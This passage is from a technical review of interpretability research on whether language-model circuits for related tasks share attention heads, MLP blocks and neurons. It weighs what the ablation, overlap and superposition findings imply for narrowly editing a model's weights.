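| Circuit kept | Share of the copy circuit's units it contains | Accuracy on copying |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 42% | 90% |
| Echo | 56% | 83% |
| Swap | 54% | 65% |
| Shift | 55% | 16% |
| Reverse | 57% | 0% |

The repeat circuit contains fewer than half of the copy circuit's units but still copies well, while the reverse circuit contains more of them but cannot copy. Mondorf and colleagues describe the copy circuit as largely embedded in the others, but because the shares are so close to one half, the others may copy partly by other means. The copy circuit has 0% accuracy on the repeat task, even though a model could in principle repeat a string by copying it twice.

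Part of the explanation may be the ablation method. When Mondorf and colleagues tested the reverse circuit on copying, they held all other units at their average values from reversal prompts, and those averages may push the model towards reversing. The choice of ablation does affect which units end up in a circuit. They also searched for circuits with zero ablation, and the copy circuit they found that way had an overlap of only 0.19 with the one found using average values. That is less than the latter's overlap with most of the other operations' circuits.

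They also found that averaging over all output tokens can make circuits look more interchangeable than they are. They scored how closely a circuit's output matched the full model's on a scale from 0 to 1. On swap prompts, the copy circuit scored 0.64 across the whole output. But swapping changes only the first and last symbols, so a circuit that copies the string gets the others right. On the tokens where the two operations give different answers, the copy circuit scored 0.01.

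Mondorf and colleagues also merged pairs of circuits by keeping every unit in either one. Some merged circuits could perform tasks that neither original could. The repeat circuit had 6% accuracy on echo and the reverse circuit had 0%, but the merged circuit reached 78%. Merging swap and reverse raised accuracy on shift from at most 7% to 33%. They take this as a sign of some modularity. But echo is not obviously a combination of repeating and reversing. They suggest that merging may instead move the activations towards a state suited to another operation that the full model can already perform.

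Merging could also reduce accuracy. The reverse circuit alone reversed strings with 96% accuracy, but merging it with the repeat circuit lowered this to 10%, even though the merged circuit kept every unit of the reverse circuit. The added units may have interfered, or the cause may again have been the averages, which in the merged circuit came from repeat prompts. Keeping a task's circuit intact was therefore not enough to preserve the task when the rest of the network changed, so an engineer who avoids editing that circuit could still damage the task.

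### Parts that related tasks do not share

If two related tasks differ in only one step, an engineer might be able to edit the components responsible for that step and leave the rest alone. In *The Same but Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for such components by comparing English and Chinese, whose grammars partly overlap.

One study began with the indirect-object task, which works in much the same way in English and Chinese. For each head in BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model, it counted how often the head's contribution to the residual stream exceeded a fixed threshold, using 50 prompts in each language. The English and Chinese frequencies had a correlation of 0.72. As a control, the study compared the English indirect-object task with an English past-tense task and found a correlation of 0.48. Many of the heads that the two English tasks shared were also active in Chinese,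 so the model may use them for almost any task. Path patching then showed that mostly the same heads filled the same roles in both languages.

Zhang and colleagues also compared two separately trained models with the same architecture, GPT-2 Small for English and a Chinese model, and found the same main steps in both. The models share no trained weights, so they follow a similar procedure but do not reuse components. Two tasks in one model could also follow the same procedure with different heads, as the tasks involving names and colours seem to do to some extent in GPT-2 XL.

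The past-tense task brings out a difference between the languages. After a sentence about what someone does now, the model has to complete one about what they also did yesterday. English needs a new form of the verb ("walked" after "walk"), but in the Chinese prompts the verb stays the same. Zhang and colleagues used 62 English verbs and their translations, and tested Qwen2-0.5B, a small model with good Chinese. They removed three sets of components with zero ablation:

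- Heads 21.3, 21.4 and 21.13 copy the verb in both languages. Without them, the past-tense verbs fell by 142 places on average in the model's ranking of next tokens in English, and verbs fell by 202 places in Chinese.
- Heads 19.4 and 19.5 hold back present-tense forms in English. Without them, those forms rose by 83 places on average, while the correct Chinese verb moved up by about five.
- The MLP blocks from layer 20 onwards help to produce the English past tense. Without them, the model preferred the past form to the present form in 47% of cases instead of 97%. In Chinese, the correct verb was the model's top prediction about as often as before, 24% of the time instead of 25%.

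The late MLP blocks are the clearest example of components that one task needs and a closely related task does not. But the Chinese result is weak evidence that they can be removed safely, because the model usually got the Chinese task wrong even before the ablation. The Chinese task requires only a verb already in the prompt, so tasks that draw on stored knowledge could still depend on these blocks. Removing several whole blocks is also a large intervention for changing a verb ending.

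Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, looked for separate components in a larger model, which they call Gemma-9B. They used three tasks in which the model must tell correct statements from incorrect ones by judging whether a noun agrees with the word before it ("that actress" or "that actresses"), whether a sum is right, or whether a short story about apples or similar objects ends with the right number.

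They defined a circuit, unusually, as the smallest set of heads such that, if all of them are absent, putting back any ten restores enough performance. To measure performance, they compressed the model's final-layer vector at the end of each statement to at most five dimensions and trained a simple classifier on the result. The score therefore indicates whether the model represents the difference between correct and incorrect statements, even if it would not answer correctly when asked.

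The overlap between tasks shrank when Chowdhary and colleagues compared only the heads that their search selected more reliably. At the loosest setting, the grammar and arithmetic circuits had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.20. At an intermediate setting, their overlap fell to about 0.09, slightly below the 0.10 for arithmetic and word problems. At the strictest setting, two tasks shared hardly any heads. They conclude that each task has its own "super-heads", while the less important heads are easier to share.

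If tasks do have separate super-heads, an engineer could change one task's most important heads with less risk to other tasks. But the standard for a circuit was low, because its ten heads needed to restore only a quarter of the performance lost when the most critical quarter of the layers was ablated. In arithmetic, the full model scored 0.99 and the ablated model 0.55, so a circuit needed to score only about 0.66, and guessing would score 0.5. The selected heads also varied somewhat between the 20 runs of the search, and Chowdhary and colleagues suspect that each task has several equivalent circuits. They found no dominant super-heads for word problems, so the evidence for separate super-heads comes only from grammar and arithmetic.

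### The choice of tasks and components

Although these studies use different models and methods, most of them find that related tasks share the components that perform general operations, such as detecting a repetition, recognizing a sequence or copying a token. The components that differ tend to determine what to copy or how to change it. K-MSHC fits this pattern less well, because Chowdhary and colleagues did not establish what each head does. The pattern makes the content gatherers and the late MLP blocks better targets for a narrow edit than the movers, but none of these studies tried such an edit and then tested a wide range of other behaviour.

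The tasks are not a representative sample of what language models do. Merullo and colleagues were already studying the colour task when they noticed that it called for a similar strategy to the indirect-object task. Lan and Barez chose sequences because their similarity is obvious, and Mondorf and colleagues used operations designed to be related. Using similar tasks makes it easier to explain why components recur, but the overlap is probably higher than it would be between two tasks picked at random. There are also few comparison tasks: two for Merullo and colleagues, one for Lan and Barez and one for Zhang and colleagues.

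The choice of which components to study also matters. In the indirect-object and colour tasks, the answer is already in the prompt, and attention heads move information between positions. Merullo and colleagues traced only heads for these tasks, and Chowdhary and colleagues considered only heads throughout. Tasks that rely on stored facts make more use of MLP blocks, as the capital circuit does, so overlap among heads is a poor guide to how editing an MLP block would affect those tasks.

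Most of the evidence comes from comparing the components of two circuits or testing what a circuit can do alone. Zhang and colleagues instead removed components from an otherwise complete model and measured the effect on a second task, which was a version of the first in another language. Li and Subramani ablated whole circuits and measured the damage to less closely related tasks.

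## Whether ablating one task's circuit spares other tasks

Li and Subramani compared six tasks that have much less in common than the name and colour tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In three, the model has to add two-digit numbers, evaluate a logical expression such as "true and (false or true)", or find an indirect object. The other three are multiple-choice. One asks for the colour of an object described in the prompt, and two use science exam questions from the easier and harder parts of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge benchmark. They tested five models, which were Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, a version of each trained to follow instructions, and Qwen3-4B.

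For each task, Li and Subramani compared the damage from ablating its own circuit with the damage from ablating another task's circuit. Ablating the task's own circuit did much more damage when the circuits were made of MLP neurons, but hardly any more when they were made of components.

### From single prompts to a task circuit

For each prompt x, let C(x) be the circuit that Li and Subramani build from the top-scoring K% of units, either components or neurons, and let k be the number of units in it. The circuit for the whole task, or consensus circuit, contains the units that recur in at least P% of the prompts:

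S = {u : u is in C(x) for at least P% of prompts x}

They measure consistency by comparing the size of the consensus circuit with the size of a single prompt's circuit:

Reuse@P = |S| / k

The main experiments set K to 10% and P to 50%. A neuron that entered the top 10% at random would almost never do so on half of a large set of prompts, so even a small consensus circuit shows that neurons recur more often than chance predicts. In Gemma-2-2B, each prompt's neuron circuit has about 24,000 neurons. Reuse is 29% for the colour task but only 0.7% for the harder science questions, whose consensus circuit has about 170 neurons. For components in the same model, reuse is 91% to 100% on every task.

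To test specificity, let D(t, c) be the number of percentage points of accuracy that task t loses when the researchers ablate the circuit of task c. The specificity gap for task t is

gap(t) = D(t, t) − (1/5) Σ D(t, c), summed over the five other tasks c.

If a task loses 50 points without its own circuit and an average of 10 without another task's circuit, its gap is 40 points. A gap of zero means that the task loses as much, on average, without another task's circuit as without its own.

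The gap compares how much ablating different circuits damages the same task, while an engineer who ablates one circuit wants to know how much it damages different tasks. The two comparisons can differ for a single circuit, but they give the same number when averaged over all six tasks, because each average equals the mean loss from ablating a task's own circuit minus the mean loss from ablating other tasks' circuits.

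### Damage from components and from neurons

The table gives the median reuse across all model-task pairs, the mean specificity gap, and the mean necessity, which compares the circuit with a random control.

| Circuit | Reuse@50 | Necessity | Gap, zero ablation | Gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
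| MLP neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| MLP neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

The contrast between components and neurons holds in every model under EAP-IG. The gap ranges from −0.6 to 2.7 points for components, and from 19.9 points in Llama-3.2-3B to 43.5 in Qwen3-4B for neurons.

In Gemma-2-2B, ablating a task's own neuron circuit removes all of the model's accuracy on addition and between 55% and 72% of its accuracy on the colour task and the two science tasks. Ablating another task's neuron circuit removes between 26% and 31% of its accuracy on these four tasks. The circuit for the harder science questions contains less than 0.1% of the model's neurons. Ablating it reduces accuracy on those questions much more than ablating the other tasks' circuits does, even though those circuits are about 15 times as large on average.

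In Gemma-2-2B, the logic and indirect-object tasks show no gap with either kind of unit. This is unavoidable for the logic task, because the model gets only 51% of the expressions right and guessing would give 50%. The model's mean neuron gap, about 30% of intact accuracy, therefore comes almost entirely from the other four tasks, whose mean gap is about 45%.

Ablating one task's neuron circuit still harms other tasks. A loss of 26% to 31% would be serious collateral damage for most practical edits, although it is an average and the circuits differ greatly in size. The low reuse is also a problem for editing, because the consensus circuit leaves out most of the neurons that attribution selects for any one prompt. Raising P from 50% to 75% shrinks neuron circuits by another factor of five to ten. Ablating the recurring neurons is enough to destroy accuracy on these tasks, but prompts with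 a different format might rely on neurons outside the consensus circuit.

### Removing most of the MLP blocks

The near-zero gap for components is weaker evidence about editing than it first appears, because ablating an EAP-IG circuit at K = 10% removes most of the model's MLP blocks. Going by the circuit sizes and compositions Li and Subramani report, the consensus circuits contain 19 to 24 of the 26 MLP blocks in Gemma-2-2B, 16 to 28 of the 28 in Llama-3.2-3B, and about 28 to 35 of the 36 in Qwen3-4B. Without these blocks, a model probably can't do any of the tasks, whichever task the circuit came from. An edit that slightly changes one block could have quite different effects.

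An earlier version of the paper, which used the single-gradient method, lists each task's losses. In Llama-3.2-3B, addition lost 99 points when its own circuit was ablated and 99 when the other tasks' circuits were. The harder science questions lost 40 and 41 points, the easier ones 57 and 57, and the colour task 70 and 68. These losses hardly changed when K was 5% or 30% instead of 10%. The tasks seem to have lost everything they could lose. If so, the gap would be zero even if a task depended on its own circuit much more than on the others.

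The experiments with parts of circuits support this explanation. Li and Subramani split each pair of circuits into a shared core and the components unique to each circuit, then ablated each of the three sets separately. Ablating the components found only in the addition circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks, so addition depends on components that other tasks need less. The ordinary specificity gap does not show this, because ablating any other task's circuit also removes the shared core, and that alone makes the model fail at addition.

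The contrast was much smaller for tasks other than addition. The 95% and 25% are also not fully comparable, because guessing among four options still scores about 25%. A multiple-choice task with 75% accuracy before ablation can therefore lose only two-thirds of that accuracy, whereas addition can lose all of it.

The set of addition-only components is not always small. It has four components on average in Gemma-2-2B but about 31 in Llama-3.2-3B. The addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B includes every MLP block, so these 31 components include the 7 to 12 MLP blocks missing from the other task's circuit. In the earlier version of the paper, Li and Subramani suggested selecting components by how much more they matter for one task than for others, which would leave the shared core out of the circuit from the start.

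The appendices also cover smaller circuits, which are closer to a small edit. At K = 5%, ablating a task's own circuit still damages the task nearly as much as ablating another task's circuit does, in almost all cases. The main exception is the indirect-object task in the Gemma models under EAP-IG. Even these circuits are not very small, with 10 to 12 MLP blocks in Gemma-2-2B and all 28 in the addition circuit of Llama-3.2-3B.

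The circuits become very small only at K = 1%, where the addition circuit is specific in most models. In Gemma-2-2B it consists of two MLP blocks, mostly in the last few layers, which the other tasks' circuits rarely include. The circuits for logic, indirect objects and both sets of science questions each consist of a single MLP block, apparently the same one. If so, ablating any of these circuits is the same operation and must do the same damage. The small circuits therefore provide one clear case of specificity, addition, but little information about the other tasks, at least in this model.

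The comparison between components and neurons also confounds the kind of unit with the amount of the model removed. One MLP block in Gemma-2-2B has 9,216 neurons, more than the largest of the model's six neuron-level circuits at K = 10%, so any circuit that includes a whole MLP block is larger than all six.

Larger neuron circuits are less specific. When K rises from 10% to 30%, the mean gap falls from 29.4 to 18.1 points under EAP-IG and from 26.8 to 14.8 under RelP. At K = 30%, the circuits for logic, indirect objects and colours in Gemma-2-2B have between 12,000 and 37,000 neurons, about as many as one to four MLP blocks contain. The gap is still considerable at that size, so the amount removed probably explains only part of the contrast.

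### The random control and the RelP circuits

The component circuits are also so large that their necessity is hard to interpret. The random control should have as many heads and MLP blocks as the circuit. For addition in Llama-3.2-3B, the circuit leaves no MLP blocks for the control. In Gemma-2-2B, two to seven blocks remain, but the control would need at least 19.

Li and Subramani give no rule for this case. If the random control contains fewer MLP blocks than the circuit, ablating it will tend to do less damage, and the circuit will seem more necessary than it would in a fair comparison. This doesn't affect the specificity gap, which involves no random control.

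RelP circuits contain fewer MLP blocks than EAP-IG circuits, so a matched control is easier to find. In Gemma-2-2B they have 4 to 11 blocks, which leaves at least 15 outside the circuit. Their mean necessity is only 0.11, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits. A value this low could mean that ablating the circuit and ablating the control both do little damage, or that both do a lot. The second seems more likely, because both ablations still remove several MLP blocks. If so, EAP-IG circuits may score higher partly because their controls lack MLP blocks, although EAP-IG may also be better at finding the blocks that matter.

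The RelP gap of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which have gaps of 13.1 and 13.7 points. In the other three models, the gap lies between −1.0 and 1.1. The Gemma circuits may be somewhat specific, but ablating them does little more damage than ablating random components, so they are doubtful targets for an edit.

Ablating random components can do a lot of damage in OLMo-2-1B, a small open model with only 272 components. Li and Subramani followed the model through training, and its accuracy on the colour task rose to between 93% and 98% in the last phase. Ablating the colour circuit at K = 30% lowered this to between 28% and 30%, while ablating a random set of the same size lowered it to between 38% and 63%. At K = 10%, ablating the random set did as much damage as ablating the circuit.

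Reuse also changed during training. Li and Subramani measured it at K = 10% with a stricter threshold, which required a component to recur in 95% of the prompts. Within the first 32 billion tokens, reuse reached 44% to 67%, depending on the task. Most of the later decline had happened by 399 billion tokens, and reuse was at most 26% on every task for the rest of the main training phase. High reuse early in training can't be a sign of well-developed circuits for these tasks, because the model was still close to guessing on most of them.

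### Circuits for grammar and for other abilities

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, found much less overlap between tasks. They were testing an idea from neuroscience, that the human brain handles the form of language in a network separate from the regions it uses for reasoning and world knowledge. If language models were organized the same way, circuits for "formal" tasks should resemble each other and differ from circuits for "functional" tasks.

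Hanna and colleagues chose five formal and five functional tasks. The formal tasks include making a verb agree with its subject, choosing between "she" and "he" after a gendered noun, and forming the plural of an invented word such as "trult". The functional tasks include finding indirect objects, keeping track of which object is in which box, and naming a country's capital. The five models have between two and eight billion parameters. They built edge circuits with EAP-IG, using the same 85% performance threshold as for GPT-2 Small. These circuits contain between 0.7% and 3% of the model's edges on average.

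The table gives the median Jaccard overlap between edges and the median cross-task faithfulness. A faithfulness of 1 means that one task's circuit performs the other task as well as the full model does.

| Pair of tasks | Edge overlap | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

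Formal tasks share only slightly more edges with each other than with functional tasks, so the overlaps do not support a single network for grammar. Most overlaps are well above chance, which would be about 0.01 for two circuits that each contain 2% of the edges. The highest is 0.43, between naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country. The tasks with indirect objects, boxes and coloured objects overlap by 0.27 on average, which extends Merullo and colleagues' result for names and colours to larger models.

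Cross-task faithfulness partly supports the division between formal and functional tasks. Median faithfulness is low everywhere, but a circuit usually performs better on tasks of its own kind. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the five formal tasks formed a separate cluster. In the journal version of *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026) conclude that formal tasks share a set of mechanisms, though not every formal task strictly needs all of them.

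Hanna and colleagues also looked for components and edges shared by all the circuits. Every circuit contained every MLP block, and most of the shared edges connected MLP blocks, at all depths of the model. They call this an "MLP backbone" and consider it the main source of overlap. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that leaving the backbone out lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

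Hanna and colleagues tested whether formal and functional tasks' circuits overlap only because all the prompts are in English. They added two tasks without ordinary language: arithmetic in symbols and repeating the last of four random tokens. The circuits for these tasks still overlapped with those for the formal tasks by 0.09 on average.

### Why the two studies differ

Hanna and colleagues tested what each circuit can do by itself, not whether ablating it spares another task. Low cross-task faithfulness is compatible with Li and Subramani's finding that ablating one task's components damages the others, because a component can be necessary for every task without being sufficient for any of them. That damage is unsurprising, since ablating all the components in one of Hanna and colleagues' circuits would remove every MLP block in the model.

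The choice between edges and nodes explains part of the difference in overlap, since circuits that connect the same MLP blocks differently share few edges. It doesn't explain all of it, because Hanna and colleagues also built circuits from nodes and still found low overlap for most pairs of tasks. These node circuits contain about a quarter of the model on average, and most of the models they studied have many more heads than Gemma-2-2B. Llama-3 8B, for example, has 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP blocks. Even if two of its node circuits shared all 32 MLP blocks, the blocks would make up only about 12% of each circuit, compared with more than 90% of the EAP-IG circuits in Gemma-2-2B.

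But attention heads also overlap in Li and Subramani's data. At K = 30%, about 90% of the shared components in Qwen3-4B are attention heads, and a task's circuit still overlaps with the average circuit of another task by roughly 0.5, compared with less than 0.2 for two random sets of that size. The number of MLP blocks therefore explains only some of the disagreement.

The thresholds differ as well. Li and Subramani take the same share of the model for every prompt and keep the components that recur, which may favour components that do general work on any prompt. Hanna and colleagues let circuit size vary by task, and the Jaccard overlap of two circuits can't exceed the smaller one's size divided by the larger one's. Their smallest circuit, for verb agreement, has 0.71% of the edges and their largest, for coloured objects, has 3.00%, so these two can overlap by at most 0.24.

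Even so, most of the other tasks' circuits include a large share of the verb-agreement circuit. Hanna and colleagues also caution that a threshold other than 85% could change their results.

Li and Subramani's tasks are probably more alike than they seem. Three of the six require the model to answer with a letter, and two of those come from the same benchmark. According to the earlier version of the paper, the corrupted prompt for a science question repeats the question with the answers reordered. Components that recall scientific facts may respond much the same to both prompts and so receive low scores. The resulting circuits may reflect how the model picks a letter more than what it knows about science.

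The overlaps fit this interpretation. Under RelP, the component circuits for colours and science questions overlap by 0.46 to 0.86, even though the tasks have little else in common. The neuron circuits for the two sets of science questions overlap by 0.35 to 0.56, while no other pair of neuron circuits overlaps by more than 0.19. Task similarity does not explain all of the overlap, however, because addition has no answer letters and its component circuit still overlaps heavily with the others.

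Both studies find low overlap between circuits made of finer units. But what Hanna and colleagues call neurons are single coordinates of a component's output, like the units in Mondorf and colleagues' circuits. Hanna and colleagues warn that zero ablation of such units can do damage that isn't evidence of their role in a task. Some coordinates have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and just rounding them can ruin a model. This explanation is unlikely for MLP neurons, because Li and Subramani found a slightly larger specificity gap with mean ablation than with zero ablation.

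The low edge overlap between tasks is of limited help to an engineer who wants to edit weights. Ablating an edge leaves the sending component's other connections intact, but rewriting a matrix inside an MLP block can change what the block sends along all of its connections.

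## Why components are shared

Two tasks can share a component because both need the same operation, such as copying a token. The component may instead do general work that nearly every task needs. Or it may do unrelated work for each task, because the model represents more features than it has dimensions and so cannot give each feature its own.

The side effects of an edit should depend on why the component is shared. If two tasks use the same operation, changing it should affect both in much the same way, and a repair made for one may help the other. If the component does general processing that most tasks need, changing it should harm almost everything the model does, including untested behaviour. If the component serves two unrelated functions, ablating it harms both, but a more precise edit could spare one if the two use sufficiently different directions in activation space.

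### One operation on many inputs

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. In the text "blackboard: shared black", it raises the logit of "board". The rule works for any token, so the same head can help continue a name, a line of code or a quotation.

Induction is a general operation, but its outputs can be quite specific. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) splits attention layer outputs into learned features and finds hundreds that each stand for one predicted token, such as "board is next by induction". It also finds that some induction heads in GPT-2 Small mainly respond to long repeated passages and others to short ones. Two tasks that both need induction may therefore rely on different heads.

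Successor heads, a more specialised example, turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2". Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, identified them directly from the weights. They took a token's representation after the first MLP block, applied the head's weight matrix and computed the resulting logits. A head passes the test for "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets a higher logit than any other day. A successor head has to pass for more than half of the tokens in eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, days, months and letters. The team found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

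The strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B, head 12.0, works on representations that are roughly a sum of two parts:

representation of "February" ≈ "second in its sequence" + "month"

To test this, Gould and colleagues learned linear maps that separate the two parts, then combined the position of one token with the sequence type of another. On pairs not used for training, the result always decoded to the right token. The maps also worked for Roman numerals, which were not in the training data, except for I, V and X, which are also letters. However, the successor head did not always produce the right successor from the combined representations, so the separation is probably incomplete.

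They found a feature for each final digit within the position part. The feature for 2 is active for "2", "32", "February" and "twelve". A linear classifier trained to read the final digit from numerals also gave the right answer for 94 of 102 tokens from the other sequences. If an engineer changed how the head responds to one of these features to correct an error with numbers, the change would probably affect dates as well.

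The mover heads in GPT-2 Medium, which copy both names and colours, fit the same explanation.

### Machinery that most tasks need

Li and Subramani looked for general-purpose components in Llama-3.2-3B by taking those common to all six of their task circuits. They found 17, of which 14 are MLP blocks and three are attention heads.

The circuit with the fewest MLP blocks has about 16 of the model's 28, so the 14 that all six circuits share are close to the maximum possible. If each circuit's blocks were chosen at random, all six would share only three or four, an estimate calculated here from the circuit sizes in the paper. Heads are shared much less. Only three of the addition circuit's roughly 29 heads are in all the other circuits, although chance would give almost none.

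Li and Subramani suggest that the shared MLP blocks store knowledge, convert tokens into a more useful form and adjust information about position. This is plausible, but they did not analyse what the blocks do. They examined only the three heads, by running 16 prompts from each task and recording where each head attends from the last position:

| Head | Beginning-of-text token | Body of the prompt | Last token |
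|---|---|---|---|
| 4.10 | 76% | 10% | 2% |
| 9.21 | 42% | 39% | 14% |
| 15.18 | 14% | 74% | 2% |

Head 4.10 behaves as an attention sink. A head's attention weights have to add up to 1, so a head with nothing to retrieve still has to attend to something, usually the first token. Heads 15.18 and 9.21 attend to useful tokens. Head 15.18 gives 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems, 47% to the truth values in logical expressions and 47% to the names in the indirect-object task. Head 9.21 attends more to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions than about 90% of the model's heads do.

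These patterns suggest general roles, but where a head attends does not determine what it copies. Head 15.18 might retrieve whatever the question is about, which would make it another case of a shared operation, or it might extract something different for each task. Head 4.10, the sink, may do something at earlier positions that Li and Subramani did not record. It scored highly enough to enter all six circuits, but a head that always attended to the first token would have nearly the same output on clean and corrupted prompts and would get a low attribution score.

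The ablation results also leave open what the MLP blocks do. Ablating the core shared by two circuits did the most damage on every task except addition, so the tasks need these components. But an MLP block with thousands of neurons could be necessary because it does one general job or a different job for each task. The low overlap between neuron circuits favours the second possibility. The tasks seem to depend on the same blocks but mostly on different neurons within them, at least among the neurons that recur across prompts.

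### Superposition

Unrelated functions can share a component without interfering if they use separate neurons or separate directions, but in superposition they can't be fully separated. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard model, in which an activation is the sum of the directions of all the features present, each multiplied by its strength. A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles, so if a model represents three features in it, some of their directions must overlap.

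Take three directions of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart:

a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87)

Later components read a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction. If only feature b is present, the activation is (−0.5, 0.87), and the readings are −0.5 for a, 1 for b and −0.5 for c. A non-linear function then replaces negative values with zero, which gives the correct readings of 0, 1 and 0. If a and b are both present, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. Such errors are rare when the features are rare. If each feature is present in 1% of texts, independently of the others, a given pair appears together in only one text in 10,000.

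Suppose an engineer removes feature a by setting the first coordinate to zero. When only b is present, the activation changes from (−0.5, 0.87) to (0, 0.87), and the reading for b falls from 1 to 0.75. The edit has weakened b on a text where a was absent. Strengthening a can do more harm. Adding 2a to the original activation gives (1.5, 0.87), and the reading for b falls to zero.

A polysemantic unit, which responds to several unrelated features, is not necessarily a sign of superposition. For example, two features with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) each activate both neurons, so ablating either neuron damages both features. But the directions are at right angles, so a change along one does not affect the other. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by whether feature directions overlap and can still be read back, rather than by how individual neurons respond.

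Polysemantic attention heads seem to be common. Kissane and colleagues estimate that at least 90% of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small have several unrelated roles. Each of their learned features has a direction that spans all the heads in a layer. They measured a head's share of a feature as the length of that head's part of the direction divided by the total length of all the parts. For each head, they inspected the ten features with the largest shares. In the first four layers, they mainly found features for single tokens and pairs of tokens, but the heads there also responded to specific verbs and fragments of names.

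The 90% figure depends on human judgement about which features are related, and this is difficult to judge. For each grammatical relation between words, *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (2024) found roughly 5 to 15 heads that often responded most strongly, and some, such as head 2.4, recurred across relations. The paper suggests that relations people treat as distinct may not be distinct for the model. Some apparently unrelated roles could therefore be one operation that researchers have not recognised.

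*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites a four-layer transformer in which one head does different jobs in different contexts. Ablating such a head shows that it matters but not which of its jobs matters. The paper also claims that larger models pack more functions into each head. Merullo and colleagues instead suggested that larger models have more paths available and reuse the same heads less.

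Tasks can share a head for more than one reason. The successor head in Pythia-1.4B continues sequences such as numbers and months, and it also completes acronyms. Editing it to change how the model counts would affect months too, because both use the same operation. The edit might also affect acronyms, but only because they use the same head.

### Experiments that separate the explanations

Three kinds of experiment can help to tell these cases apart. The table gives the result that each explanation predicts.

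| Explanation | Same function on both tasks? | Separable directions? | Does an intervention transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared operation | Yes | For the inputs and outputs, but not the operation | Yes, to tasks that use the operation |
| General machinery | Yes, on almost any text | No | Yes, to almost any task |
| Unrelated functions | No | Yes, except where they overlap | Only as a side effect of overlap |

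The most common tests check what a component does. Merullo and colleagues showed that the mover heads copy tokens in both tasks they studied, and Gould and colleagues tested one operation on eight kinds of sequence. For the three shared heads in Llama-3.2-3B, the only evidence is their attention patterns.

Two studies also provide some evidence of separable directions. Gould and colleagues separated a token's position in a sequence from the type of sequence it belongs to. Franco and colleagues found that the same heads receive different signals for different prompts, even within the indirect-object task. An editor might use such differences to change a head's behaviour on one task, but neither study made such an edit and measured the damage to other tasks.

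Researchers have less often studied whether interventions transfer between tasks. Merullo and colleagues came close to testing this when they used what they knew about inhibition heads from the name task to repair the colour task. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) tested the same kind of intervention across many tasks, making individual heads in translation models attend almost entirely to a chosen related word. With some heads, such as 18.6 and 18.14 in EuroLLM 1.7B, this improved results for different word relations, language directions and linguistic phenomena. The paper infers that the outputs of these "general-purpose" heads have something in common that helps with several tasks, but it leaves the details to future work.

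Li and Subramani argue that earlier studies of related tasks could not show whether the tasks share components because they use the same algorithm or because tasks in general need those components. Their results support this criticism, because addition and science questions share most of their components even though they have no obvious algorithm in common. But ablating a whole component removes everything in it, so it cannot show whether the component is general machinery or a collection of unrelated functions. The successor head is the only case here with evidence of all three kinds. There is no comparable study of the shared MLP blocks, which matter most for editing stored facts.

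### Training models to share less

OpenAI researchers have tried to reduce sharing during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many units.

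They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that achieved a target loss. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary (dense) model with the same loss on its training data. Ablating a task's circuit severely harmed performance on that task.

The circuit for quotation marks is simple enough to follow in full. One neuron in the first MLP block detects a quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. A head in layer 10 then attends to the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. These two neurons and the two channels the head uses have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only nine. The other 32 may contribute to other behaviour.

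Gao and colleagues acknowledge that circuits for more complex tasks still spread concepts over units that also perform other tasks, though much less than in dense models. Their main measure of success is circuit size, which does not show whether ablating one circuit would impair the other 19 tasks, because two small circuits can still share units.

A weight-sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, for both training and use, as a dense model of similar ability. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

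They therefore also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single and passed the change across a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit for a different task had a weaker effect. This is a promising way to find editable directions in a dense model, but both models had only four layers, and the experiment measured the intended change and did not measure collateral damage.

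*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained one by one, far more than in dense models. But according to *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), a replication by Drori found that the small, readable circuits in weight-sparse models can misrepresent what the model computes.

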